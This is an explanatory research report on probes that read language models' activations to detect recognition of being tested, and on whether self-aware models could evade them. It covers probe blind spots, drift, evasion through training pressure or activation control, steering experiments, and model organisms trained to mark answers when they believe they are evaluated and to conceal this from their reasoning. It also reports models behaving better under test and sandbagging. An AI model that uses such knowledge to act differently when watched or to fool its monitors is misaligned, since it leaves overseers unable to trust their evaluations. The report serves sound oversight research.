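# Whether self-aware models could evade or obscure probes for test awareness

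## What test awareness is and how a probe looks for it

Test awareness, which much of the research literature calls evaluation awareness, is a language model's recognition that an exchange is part of an evaluation and not ordinary use. Before releasing a model, developers give it prompts and tasks and use its responses to predict how it will behave with the public. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Researchers therefore look for test awareness inside the model with probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers the model computes while it processes text. A probe that finds no test awareness is reassuring only if it would have detected any that was present. It might miss some because training might move the internal signal of test awareness somewhere the probe does not measure, or because a model that knows enough about itself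 might be able to control that signal.

### Recognising a test, saying so, acting on it

Every benchmark assumes that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in deployment, an assumption that Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) spell out in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measure how far that assumption fails. They compare a safety measure $S$, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, across two contexts $c_1$ and $c_2$ that match in meaning but differ in how much they resemble an evaluation. The gap is $|S_{c_1} - S_{c_2}|$. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when they look like a benchmark and 80% of the same requests when they seem to come from a customer, the gap is 15 percentage points, and the benchmark overstates the model's safety by that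 much. Capability tests can also mislead, because a model that holds back looks less dangerous than it is. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list models' increasing tendency to distinguish test settings from real use among the year's key developments, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising an evaluation, verbalising that recognition and acting on it, since each can occur without the others. A model may remark that a question looks like a benchmark item and then answer as it would have answered anyone. It may also recognise the test, write nothing about it, and refuse a request that it would otherwise have granted. Nayan and colleagues add that shallow formatting cues can shift behaviour even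 when the model has no reusable internal representation of "this is a test". Of the three, acting on recognition is the one that damages a safety test, and there is some evidence that models do it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing) reports that misaligned behaviour rose moderately when Anthropic suppressed one internal direction linked to test awareness.

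Test awareness is verbalised if a model states it in its reasoning or answer, and unverbalised if it exists only in the model's internal state. Developers usually measure how often models verbalise it, by having another language model search the text for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fall in that rate is hard to interpret because the newer model may recognise fewer tests, or may recognise as many and mention fewer. The paper cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%) but brought the subject up unasked less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

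### Self-awareness as working knowledge

The research uses "self-aware" in a narrow sense. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines situational awareness by three conditions. The model knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it; it can recognise which of those stages it is in, where the stages differ enough for anyone to tell; and its knowledge is self-locating, meaning that the model applies it to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. A model could likewise have absorbed many papers on how developers monitor models like it and still make no use of them.

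Berglund and colleagues call this "a form of self-awareness", but it is functional and does not depend on consciousness. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, stress that situational awareness comes in degrees, can be measured with behavioural tests, and differs from awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense. They also give a hypothetical example relevant to probes, in which a model with enough of this knowledge might work out which lies existing interpretability tools could catch, and then give only answers that those tools cannot show to be false.

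Being aware of a test on a given occasion takes much less self-knowledge than evading a probe would. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the model recalls a known benchmark from its training data, from meta reasoning, where it infers from the context that someone is testing a particular ability. A model that has merely seen the question before may know almost nothing about monitors or its own internals. So even plentiful evidence of test awareness doesn't show that a model knows enough about itself to evade a probe.

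### Building a linear probe

Asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test may create the awareness the question is meant to measure. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the sort of question a tester would ask. Researchers do still ask models directly. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), for example, appends closed questions to finished transcripts and calls them "probe questions". These are unrelated to the probes discussed in the rest of this report, which read a model's internal numbers and so leave the prompt unchanged.

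A probe for test awareness takes its input from the model's residual stream. Current language models are built on the transformer, which splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector of thousands of numbers, which every layer reads from and adds to. These running vectors make up the residual stream, and their values at a given layer are the model's activations there. A linear probe scores those activations along a single direction.

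Heidari and colleagues, following a recipe by Hua and colleagues, start with 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair share a task and differ only in framing: one announces a real user, the other an AI evaluator. They run each prompt through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the prompt's last token. Then they subtract one set from the other and average, which gives the same result as subtracting the two group means. Whatever the paired prompts have in common cancels out, and what remains should be the trace of the framing. Write $a_\ell(x)$ for the activations at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$. With $n$ pairs, the direction and the score are

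$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{deploy}})\Big), \qquad \hat v_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}, \qquad s_\ell(x) = a_\ell(x)\cdot \hat v_\ell .$$

Dividing $v_\ell$ by its length gives a unit vector. The dot product of a new prompt's activations with this vector is the prompt's score, and the probe flags a test when the score is above a threshold $t$. A high score here indicates a test, but in Heidari and colleagues' paper it indicates deployment because they subtract in the opposite order.

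Other teams vary the details. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, average the score over all of a prompt's tokens. They built 480 probes for one model, one for each combination of its 80 layers and six training sets, and kept the best from each set. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why a plain difference of means can be a good choice, based on their search for a direction that encodes whether a statement is true. The standard alternative, logistic regression, finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. If another property overlaps with the intended one, the regression tilts its direction to get around the overlap, and the result can point away from the intended property. The difference of means avoids this tilt, but it can still pick up a property that rises and falls with the intended one in the training prompts. A probe for truth may therefore detect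 whether a statement is probable, and a probe for test awareness may detect exam-style formatting.

### A probe with two numbers

Suppose a model had only two activations at the chosen layer. They average (3, 1) over the test prompts and (1, 1) over the deployment prompts. The difference of the means is (2, 0), which scales to the direction (1, 0), so a prompt's score is its first activation. The threshold is 2, halfway between the average scores of 3 and 1.

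Now a new prompt produces (1.2, 4). The probe ignores the second number, however large it is, so the score is 1.2 and the verdict is deployment. The second number might encode the prompt's language, or it might encode recognition of a test, based on a cue that never varied in the paired prompts, which the model goes on to use. The probe gives the same score in both cases. Lowering the threshold below 1.2 would help little, because it would then be very close to the deployment average and the probe would flag many ordinary prompts.

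A real model has thousands of activations per token, while this one has two. The blind spot is larger in a real model because the score still determines the activations' position along only one direction.

### How researchers grade a probe

A probe's true-positive rate is the share of test prompts it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of deployment prompts it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold. Suppose three test prompts score 3.5, 3.7 and 1.8 on the two-number probe, and three deployment prompts score 0.3, 0.5 and 2.2. At a threshold of 2, the probe flags two of the three test prompts and one of the three deployment prompts. At 2.5, it flags the same two test prompts and no deployment prompts. Nguyen and colleagues set their threshold by maximising Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which here is 0.33 at a threshold of 2 and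 0.67 at 2.5.

Because results depend so much on the threshold, papers mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. The six scores above make nine pairs of a test prompt with a deployment prompt, and the test prompt scores higher in all of them except 1.8 against 2.2, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. *EvalDetectBench* reports AUROC as its main measure because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how many prompts of each kind are in the sample.

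A probe's AUROC depends on the prompts used to test it, so the two-number probe could score a perfect 1 and still have its blind spot if none of those prompts resembled (1.2, 4). A high AUROC also shows only that the information can be decoded, which *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* distinguishes from the model using it. The most awkward problem is that researchers label a prompt by where it came from, a benchmark or a log of real conversations, while a probe for test awareness should track what the model took the prompt to be. Donnelly and colleagues note that these can differ, because a model may treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request and some users test models with trick prompts. If a model doesn't recognize a benchmark item as a test, a probe that correctly reads "no recognition" is marked wrong.

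### Four explanations of a silent probe

If a probe stays below its threshold throughout a developer's safety test, the model may be unaware that it is being tested. Some tests imitate ordinary work well. UK AISI (2026) asked models to distinguish records of the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from runs that its test set-up had produced on standard tasks. The models' accuracy was close to chance. If the model is unaware, the probe is right, and the 4 in (1.2, 4) encodes something irrelevant to test awareness.

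The model may also recognise the test while the probe misses this for ordinary reasons, either because it is a poor probe or because the inputs differ from those used to build it. Nayan and colleagues describe a finding that probes built by contrasting benchmark questions with chat mostly track the format of the prompt. Such a probe would be of little use on a test written as casual conversation. A probe that looks for a single direction may also be too narrow. Nguyen and colleagues point to work that found more than 800 mutually orthogonal directions, each of which made a model write code.

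Representation drift is a change, as a by-product of training, in how the model encodes something. Heidari and colleagues found a harmless instance when they built the same probe at successive stages in the training of two open models from the Olmo 3 family. The cosine similarity (1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles) between the base model's probe direction and those of its later versions was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger, or turns of roughly 44 and 34 degrees. In the two-number model, suppose the deployment average stays at (1, 1) and the test average stays 2 units away, but along a direction with cosine 0.72 to the old one. The test average is now about (2.44, 2.39). The old probe's score for it falls from 3 to 2.44, so the margin over the threshold shrinks from 1 to 0.44 and more tests will score below it, even though the model still separates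 tests from deployment as well as before.

Evasion is the explanation that worries people. The model still has test awareness and uses it, but the probe misses it because training against the probe, or the model's own control, hid it. Training can do this without anyone intending it. Training pressure here means any influence of a probe's readings on what training rewards or on which model the developer keeps, so a team that trains several candidates and releases the one with the lowest probe readings has applied training pressure. The other route is activation control, a model's ability to change its own activations deliberately, and self-knowledge would matter for this route.

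The score is 1.2 in all these cases. Adjusting the threshold can't separate them, because the projection has already discarded the second number. Separating them takes other evidence, which works better for some of the four than for others. If behaviour changes when the prompt looks less like a test, the model was probably aware. A trial on unfamiliar prompts can expose an ordinary miss, if it is run before any further training. Building a new probe on the current model and comparing directions will show that an encoding has moved, but not why, and only the cause distinguishes drift from evasion by training. To identify the cause, a developer would need the training record or, better, a second model that went through the same training without the probe's readings. Activation control would not show up in that record, so assessing it requires finding out whether models can shift their own activations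 on purpose, and by how much.

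## What probes detect and miss when nothing is hiding

Knowing how often probes miss test awareness when a model isn't evading them helps developers judge whether a particular miss is due to evasion. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so outside researchers can record their activations. There is no sign that the developers of these models trained them against probes for test awareness, and several of the models are older than the probes. If a probe misses something in one of these models, evasion is very probably not the cause.

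### A probe for Llama-3.3-70B

Nguyen and colleagues built the probe they used for most of their results from pairs of prompts. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each once with the answer that means yes and once with the answer that means no. The probe's direction was the average difference between the model's activations at the two answers. They tested it on prompts labeled as testing or deployment from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what models know about themselves. The probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for a count of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction, so the probe was detecting more than length or punctuation.

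A probe with an AUROC of 0.816 can still miss most tests, so the absence of a flag is less reassuring than the score suggests. Suppose the scores of tests and of deployment prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and a developer sets the threshold so that the probe flags only 5% of deployment prompts. It then flags only about 35% of tests, or about 18% if the AUROC is 0.7. The published figure is probably a little high, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers on the same SAD prompts that they used to report the score.

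A probe this weak would still fire on some prompts in a test suite if its misses were independent. With an AUROC of 0.7, it would fire on about 18 of 100 test prompts, compared with 5 of 100 deployment prompts. But misses can share a cause, and the probe could then miss the whole suite.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the probe on four tests of deception. It flagged every prompt in a set about insider trading, 94.2% in one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a capability test), 80.6% in a set of role-plays, and only 37.0% in a set called AI Liar. The researchers suspect that the AI Liar prompts score low because they are concise and resemble real situations. If so, the model may have taken most of them for real, and the probe was right not to flag them. But the probe may also depend on something that short prompts lack. Among the prompts with the most extreme scores, the researchers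 found that those on the deployment side tended to be slightly shorter, and those on the test side often had more structure or formatting. The probe also flagged some deployment prompts that looked like benchmark maths, including one that asked for the three least common values in a list.

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) turned that observation into a procedure in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite 371 role-play prompts to be shorter and less structured, scored five versions of each with the same probe, and kept the version that scored most like deployment. The share of prompts on the deployment side of the threshold rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Some rise was guaranteed because the probe selected the rewrites. The increase also doesn't show whether the new prompts were more realistic to the model or the probe was responding to their length and structure.

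### Whether the signal grows with model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same questions and the same SAD test to models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. They report that test awareness follows a power law in model size. For a model with $N$ parameters, this would mean

$$\lvert \text{AUROC} - 0.5 \rvert \approx c\,N^{k}, \qquad k > 0,$$

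where the AUROC is that of the model's best layer. A law like this would let developers forecast the test awareness of models that nobody has built yet. The paper shows a smoothed trend line, though, and gives no fitted value for $c$ or $k$. No power law could hold for long here in any case, because the left-hand side cannot exceed 0.5. Taking the absolute value is also a generous choice. A probe that ranks deployment prompts above tests seven times out of ten has an AUROC of 0.3, and it counts as much towards the law as a probe that gets seven out of ten right.

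The choice of models matters more. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen family because its patterns looked anomalous, and they report in their appendix that the signal in Qwen models does not increase with size. Gemma-3-27B also departs from the trend. They claim 15 models in the abstract but name only ten outside the Qwen family. For one of those ten, GPT-OSS-20B, the peak depended heavily on the chat template, the fixed text that separates a user's message from the model's reply.

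Nayan and colleagues later used the same probing method on about three dozen models of up to 14 billion parameters. The strongest signal, an AUROC of 0.860, came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one of the smallest. Among the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, the AUROC rose with size, from 0.680 at 1 billion parameters to 0.755 at 4 billion and 0.810 at 12 billion. In Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off, it fell from 0.750 at 1.7 billion to 0.684 at 14 billion. The signal therefore seems to grow with size only in some model families. These results don't show what happens at 70 billion parameters and beyond. When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly whether a chat transcript came from an evaluation, a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to the AUROC, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17.

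### Separating layout from purpose

In most data sets, a probe can distinguish tests from user messages by layout alone, because benchmark questions have lettered options and fixed headings while users write loose sentences. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) made layout and test status vary independently, using four groups of prompts run through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two groups have the layout usual for their type: questions from three benchmarks of general knowledge, science and maths, and opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The third group contains ShareGPT messages that another language model recast as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, giving deployment prompts in benchmark layout. The fourth contains tests in casual form, taken from the opening lines of MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning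 about dialogue. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the user messages, whose medians had been 248 and 113 characters.

The standard probe was trained on the usual two groups. The paired probe was trained on all four, with tests in both layouts as one class and deployment prompts in both layouts as the other. The table shows the share of each group that each probe labelled as a test at layer 24. Results at other layers were similar.

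| Probe | Benchmark questions (test) | Dialogue openings (test) | User messages (deployment) | User messages in benchmark layout (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

A model with two activations shows how this pattern can arise. Let the first activation be 3 for benchmark layout and 0 for free text, and let the second be 1 for a test and 0 for deployment. Benchmark questions then sit at (3, 1) and ordinary user messages at (0, 0), so a difference-of-means probe points along (3, 1), or roughly (0.95, 0.32) at unit length. The two groups score 3.16 and 0, which puts the threshold at the midpoint, 1.58. The probe classifies a user message in benchmark layout, at (3, 0), as a test because it scores 2.85. It classifies a casual test, at (0, 1), as deployment because it scores 0.32. If the training data includes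 all four groups in equal numbers, the tests average (1.5, 1) and the deployment prompts (1.5, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the probe no longer responds to layout.

Changing the tone did not have the same effect. When the rewriting model gave user messages a formal academic style but left them as free text, the standard probe labelled almost none of them as tests. Small details of layout did affect the probe's labels. An early batch of multiple-choice rewrites contained stray answers, and after Devbunova removed them, the share that the probe labelled as tests rose from 55–70% to about 94%.

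There is reason to doubt that the paired probe detects test awareness either. Its 7.2% error comes from held-out prompts of the same four kinds it was trained on, so it may have learned to recognise the four sources instead. It also labelled every dialogue opening as a test, although a single line of conversation gives a reader hardly any reason to suspect one, and Devbunova describes this group as a proxy. The standard probe's 0% on these openings may not be a miss, since the model may not have recognised them as tests. Both probes labelled as deployment all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for safety testing.

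The 94.5% figure counts most directly against earlier claims based on probes trained on benchmarks and chat. Nguyen and colleagues trained their probe, which Chaudhary and colleagues rebuilt for their own models, on questions with the same layout in both classes, so layout cannot have shaped the probe's direction in the same way. Layout could still have inflated the probe's scores if the tests in SAD differ in layout from the deployment prompts.

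Nayan and colleagues came closest to checking this. They built probes from contrastive questions for ten Gemma models and applied them to Devbunova's four groups. The best-layer AUROC ranged from 0.631 to 0.752, so the probes still pick up some signal when layout no longer reveals the answer. However, the best layer matched the one on SAD in only two of the ten models, and averages across layers ranged from 0.459 to 0.601. A developer monitoring a real test has to choose the layer in advance and would probably get a lower AUROC than the best-layer figures.

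### Measures that barely agree

Nayan and colleagues argue that test awareness is not one capability. They collected six measures across their models, including how well a model labels chat transcripts as evaluation or real use, how well it labels Devbunova's four groups, how strong its probe signal is, and how much a change of framing alters its answers to harmful requests. If these all measured one ability, a model that ranked high on one should tend to rank high on the rest. They compared the rankings using Spearman's $\rho$, which runs from −1 to 1. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated, with models that were better at labelling transcripts being less swayed by the framing of harmful requests ($\rho = -0.79$). The correlation between transcript labelling and probe signal strength was −0.11.

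The lack of significant correlations is weaker evidence than it appears. With 32 to 36 models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.35 in size to be significant, and noise in either measure pulls it towards zero. The probe signal is certainly noisy, because it is the highest AUROC across all of a model's layers. Still, if a model is good at spotting evaluations when asked, a developer can infer very little from that about whether a probe will detect awareness in it.

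The transcript results also show how much models themselves depend on layout. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.676 on transcripts but 0.508, almost exactly chance, on Devbunova's four groups. No model exceeded 0.622 on those groups, although the dialogue openings make them an unfair test.

Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on SAD prompts for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and tested it on held-out prompts with extra text added. The model's accuracy at labelling the prompts fell from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC never dropped below 0.98. This seems to support the probes, and the researchers infer that the added text disrupted the model's answers but left an internal representation of the test intact.

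The added text suggests a different explanation for the largest falls in accuracy. In those two conditions, every prompt opened with a statement that the assistant was being tested. The model then labelled more prompts as tests, by 29 and 42 percentage points, and its accuracy fell because the answer key still counted half of the prompts as deployment. The original wording still followed the new opening, so a probe that had learned where the prompts came from would have kept its score whatever the model now took its situation to be. Nayan and colleagues take the near-chance score of a difference-of-means probe to rule out leaked test items, but that score does not rule out a logistic probe that recognises sources.

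### Probe scores and verbalised awareness

Heidari and colleagues tested six open models from four families, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They measured how well their probe distinguished MASK prompts from WildChat prompts. MASK is a benchmark that puts a model in a role and pressures it to state a falsehood, and WildChat is a collection of real users' conversations. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model.

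Layout could be inflating these scores too. Heidari and colleagues consider this unlikely because the two prompts in each of their 16 training pairs match in style, length and topic. But the scores come from comparing MASK with WildChat, which they acknowledge differ in all three respects. If the direction overlaps even slightly with one of those differences, the AUROC can rise without any recognition. Their control was a set of random directions, which stayed near 0.5. This is a weak control, because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the other, and in thousands of dimensions it is seldom close to any particular difference between the prompts. They don't report stronger tests, such as a comparison with a direction derived from pairs that differ only in layout, or a test on Devbunova's user messages in benchmark layout.

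The results for Nemotron-49B give reason to doubt that its probe detected recognition of tests. At the last token, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers, which have done little processing of the prompt, and stayed near chance in later layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the score over all tokens, the middle and late layers tended to score WildChat higher than MASK, the reverse of what was expected, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A threshold set on maths and trivia benchmarks therefore gave mostly wrong classifications on this one. If the probe's direction encoded recognition of tests, it should not reverse from one benchmark to the next.

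Probes can be checked against verbalised awareness, which does not depend on where a prompt came from. If a probe detects recognition, it should score prompts as more test-like when the model goes on to remark that it may be facing a test. Heidari and colleagues sampled three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had another language model grade them from 0 to 3 for such remarks. In every model, at least 93.9% of the responses scored 0. The absolute correlation between probe score and grade stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models its peak was lower than that of random directions. The peak was higher than that of random directions in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124).

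These correlations were bound to be small, because there was so little verbalised awareness to predict. Suppose a share $p$ of the responses contains some remark about a test and all the others are tied at zero. Even a probe that ranked every response with a remark above every response without one would reach only about

$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{3p(1-p)} .$$

For Nemotron, $p$ is 0.17%, or five responses out of 3,000, and the ceiling is 0.07. The ceiling for Gemma4-31B is about 0.20. With ceilings this low, we can learn almost nothing about the probe from those two models. The Qwen and Olmo models had ceilings between about 0.31 and 0.41, high enough for a good probe to stand out, but the probe mostly did not. The random baseline is strict because it is the highest of ten draws, but a probe that developers mean to rely on should beat it comfortably.

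The grades are also uncertain. Heidari and colleagues tried a second grading prompt with looser instructions and a scale from 0 to 100. Between 57% and 67% of responses from fine-tuned Olmo models received a positive score with this prompt, compared with between 3% and 6% with the stricter one. They then examined 80 responses that scored near the top with the looser prompt and zero with the stricter one. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. In most of the others, the model reasoned about its assigned role or its instructions.

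The weak correlation has two plausible explanations. The models may recognise many tests without mentioning them, in which case the probe could be right and the remarks a poor guide. Or the probe may separate MASK from WildChat by something other than recognition. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made some of the models mention tests more often, so the direction has some connection to talk of tests, but this doesn't establish what the probe's ordinary readings mean.

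### How far the direction drifts without pressure

The Olmo 3 models are useful for measuring drift because their developer published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage of training. The base model learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and a last stage produces the "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers. Heidari and colleagues built a new probe for each checkpoint after all the training had ended, so the probes' readings cannot have influenced the training.

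Nearly all the change in direction happened during supervised fine-tuning, which accounts for the cosine similarities mentioned earlier, 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Among the three later stages, the cosine similarity was at least 0.998 in both models, an angle of less than 4 degrees, so the change in direction would barely affect a probe trained after supervised fine-tuning and then used on Think.

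A probe can start to miss tests even if the direction stays the same. In the earlier example, tests average a score of 3, deployment prompts average 1 and the threshold is 2. If fine-tuning lowered every prompt's score by 1, the direction would not change and the cosine would be 1. But the average test would now score 2, which is the threshold, so about half of the tests would go unflagged. Cosine similarity does not measure this kind of shift, so a developer has to compare average scores too.

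The amount of test awareness can change even when the direction stays stable. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with some sign of verbalised awareness rose from 3.8% after preference optimisation to 6.1% in the Think version, while the direction hardly moved.

Judging by these figures, a cosine of 0.72 between a base model and its fine-tuned version is unremarkable as drift. The same value between two late training stages would be far outside the range Heidari and colleagues saw, and a developer would need to explain it. But this baseline comes from two models in one family. Longer reinforcement learning or different training data might turn the direction further with no probe involved.

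### Before silence counts as evasion

A claim that a model evaded a probe needs independent evidence that the model recognised the test. This could be a change in behaviour on less test-like prompts or an explicit remark in the model's reasoning, provided the grader counts only remarks about evaluation and not every mention of a role or an instruction. Without such evidence, a negative probe result may be correct, as it may have been for many of the AI Liar prompts.

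The probe must also have a record of working on that kind of prompt. Judging by the published numbers, a probe that does not fire on an unfamiliar kind of test is more likely to be poor than evaded. A convincing trial would vary layout and purpose independently, use sources the probe was not trained on, and fix the layer and threshold beforehand. No published trial described here meets all these conditions. Devbunova's paired probe was tested on sources it had been trained on, and Nayan and colleagues picked the best layer after seeing the results.

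If the probe worked earlier in training but has since stopped signaling test awareness, a rebuilt probe can show whether the direction or the average scores have shifted. Whether the shift is suspicious depends on how large a shift the same kind of training produces when nobody uses the probe's readings. So far, this has been measured only in Olmo.

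## Whether models use the signal that probes read

A probe can decode information that the model never uses. Evading a probe should be easier when the model doesn't use the signal it reads, because removing a signal that drives behaviour is likely to change that behaviour.

### Why a signal in use is harder to hide

The case for trusting a probe that reads a signal in use has three premises:

1. The model behaves better on tests because it recognises them.
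2. The layers that produce the better behaviour get that recognition from the direction the probe scores.
3. They have no other source for it.

If all three hold, evasion fails. Training, or the model's own control, could lower the probe's scores on test prompts to the level of deployment prompts, but the later layers would then receive no signal that the prompt is a test. The model would behave as it does in deployment, and the developer would get a valid result.

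If the second premise is false, the probe reads a by-product. For example, it might respond to exam-style formatting, which the model uses to lay out its answer, while the decision to refuse depends on something else. Training could then erase the by-product without changing how the model behaves in tests.

The third premise is the weakest, because a model may hold the same fact in several places. Later layers and later tokens can copy information from earlier ones. The 800 directions mentioned earlier, each of which made a model write code, suggest how much duplication is possible. In the two-number model, suppose a benchmark question raises both activations, to (3, 3), while an ordinary request stays at (1, 1), and the model is stricter about harmful requests if either number is above 2. The probe still reads only the first number. If training lowered that number to 1 on tests, the probe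 would no longer flag them, but the model would be as strict as before because the second number would still be 3.

### Steering as a causal test

Probe scores and refusals might rise together only because both depend on a prompt's wording. Steering changes the signal and leaves the wording alone. In the earlier notation, researchers replace the activations at layer $\ell$ with

$$a'_\ell(x) = a_\ell(x) + \alpha\,\hat v_\ell ,$$

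which moves the probe's score by exactly $\alpha$, because $\hat v_\ell$ has length 1. If $B$ measures behaviour, such as the probability of a refusal, then for a small push

$$\Delta B \approx \alpha\,\hat v_\ell\cdot\nabla B ,$$

where $\nabla B$ points in the direction along which $B$ rises fastest. A direction can separate tests from deployment perfectly and still be at right angles to $\nabla B$, in which case small pushes along it do nothing.

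Adding the direction to an ordinary prompt tests whether the signal is enough to change behaviour, and subtracting it from a test prompt shows whether the behaviour depends on the signal. In the example above, adding 2 to the first number for an ordinary request gives (3, 1) and makes the model stricter. Subtracting 2 from the first number for a benchmark question gives (1, 3) and doesn't change the model's behaviour. Subtraction tells us more about evasion because only subtraction bears on the third premise.

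Adding any vector to a model's activations might change its behaviour just by disturbing the model, so researchers compare the effects of their chosen vector with those of random ones. In GPT-2-XL, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that adding a random vector as long as its "anger" vector left the completions looking much the same, while adding one ten times as long visibly changed them.

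Random vectors are a weak control for steering, as they are for probes, because they are seldom close to any related concept. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They set the strength of every comparison vector so that all of them changed the model's output on neutral text by about the same amount. The real vector had a larger average effect than all 320 random ones, but that doesn't show which concept was responsible for the effect.

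Luo and colleagues also rebuilt the vector from the same prompt pairs after swapping the two prompts in randomly chosen pairs. Four of the 320 scrambled vectors had a larger effect than the original, so the original missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. This result is hard to interpret because about a quarter of the scrambled vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original, and the four with larger effects were all above 0.8. For test awareness, a more informative control would be a vector for a neighbouring concept, such as fiction or suspicion of the user.

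Researchers must also check that the steered model still works, since a model that returns nothing would also fail to comply with a harmful request. A model that detects the steering would also have new evidence that it is part of an experiment. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that seven models learned through fine-tuning to detect vectors added to their activations, and the best detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms.

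### Models trained to react to tests

The effect of steering is easiest to judge in a model known to act on test awareness. Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda built one for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), the source of the 16 prompt pairs described earlier. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the model writes type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data each part handles) during evaluations but not in deployment. Hua and colleagues trained the model to do this with a large corpus of documents, and it treats any exchange with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering the model toward deployment reduced its use of type hints.

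The experiment shows that steering can change a behaviour that depends on test awareness. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers chose both the cue and the response. A deliberately taught rule may depend more on one simple signal than the habits a model picks up in general training do.

Donnelly and colleagues built a similar model from Qwen3.5-27B, but its response to evaluation is not limited to code. They trained it on invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are under evaluation, and then trained it not to mention tests in its reasoning. They steered it at six layers with the direction from the same 16 pairs, at strengths that did not reduce its performance. The table gives the share of answers that contained the sign. The last column is for a run without steering, with a statement in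 the system prompt that the exchange was not an evaluation.

| Prompts | Unsteered | Toward test | Toward deployment | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 0.1% |

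On harmful requests and real conversations, adding or subtracting the direction had a large effect. On exam questions, the sign still appeared in nine out of ten answers after subtraction, although one statement in the system prompt removed it almost entirely. The subtraction may have been too weak for such obvious tests. If it wasn't, something else in the model must also produce the sign on exam questions, as the objection to the third premise predicts.

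The same direction was nearly useless as a detector in this model. Donnelly and colleagues used it to predict, just before the model began to reason, which answers would contain the sign. The median AUROC over four sets of prompts was 0.485, no better than chance. They had fitted the probe to the model before this training, so changes from the training may explain part of the failure.

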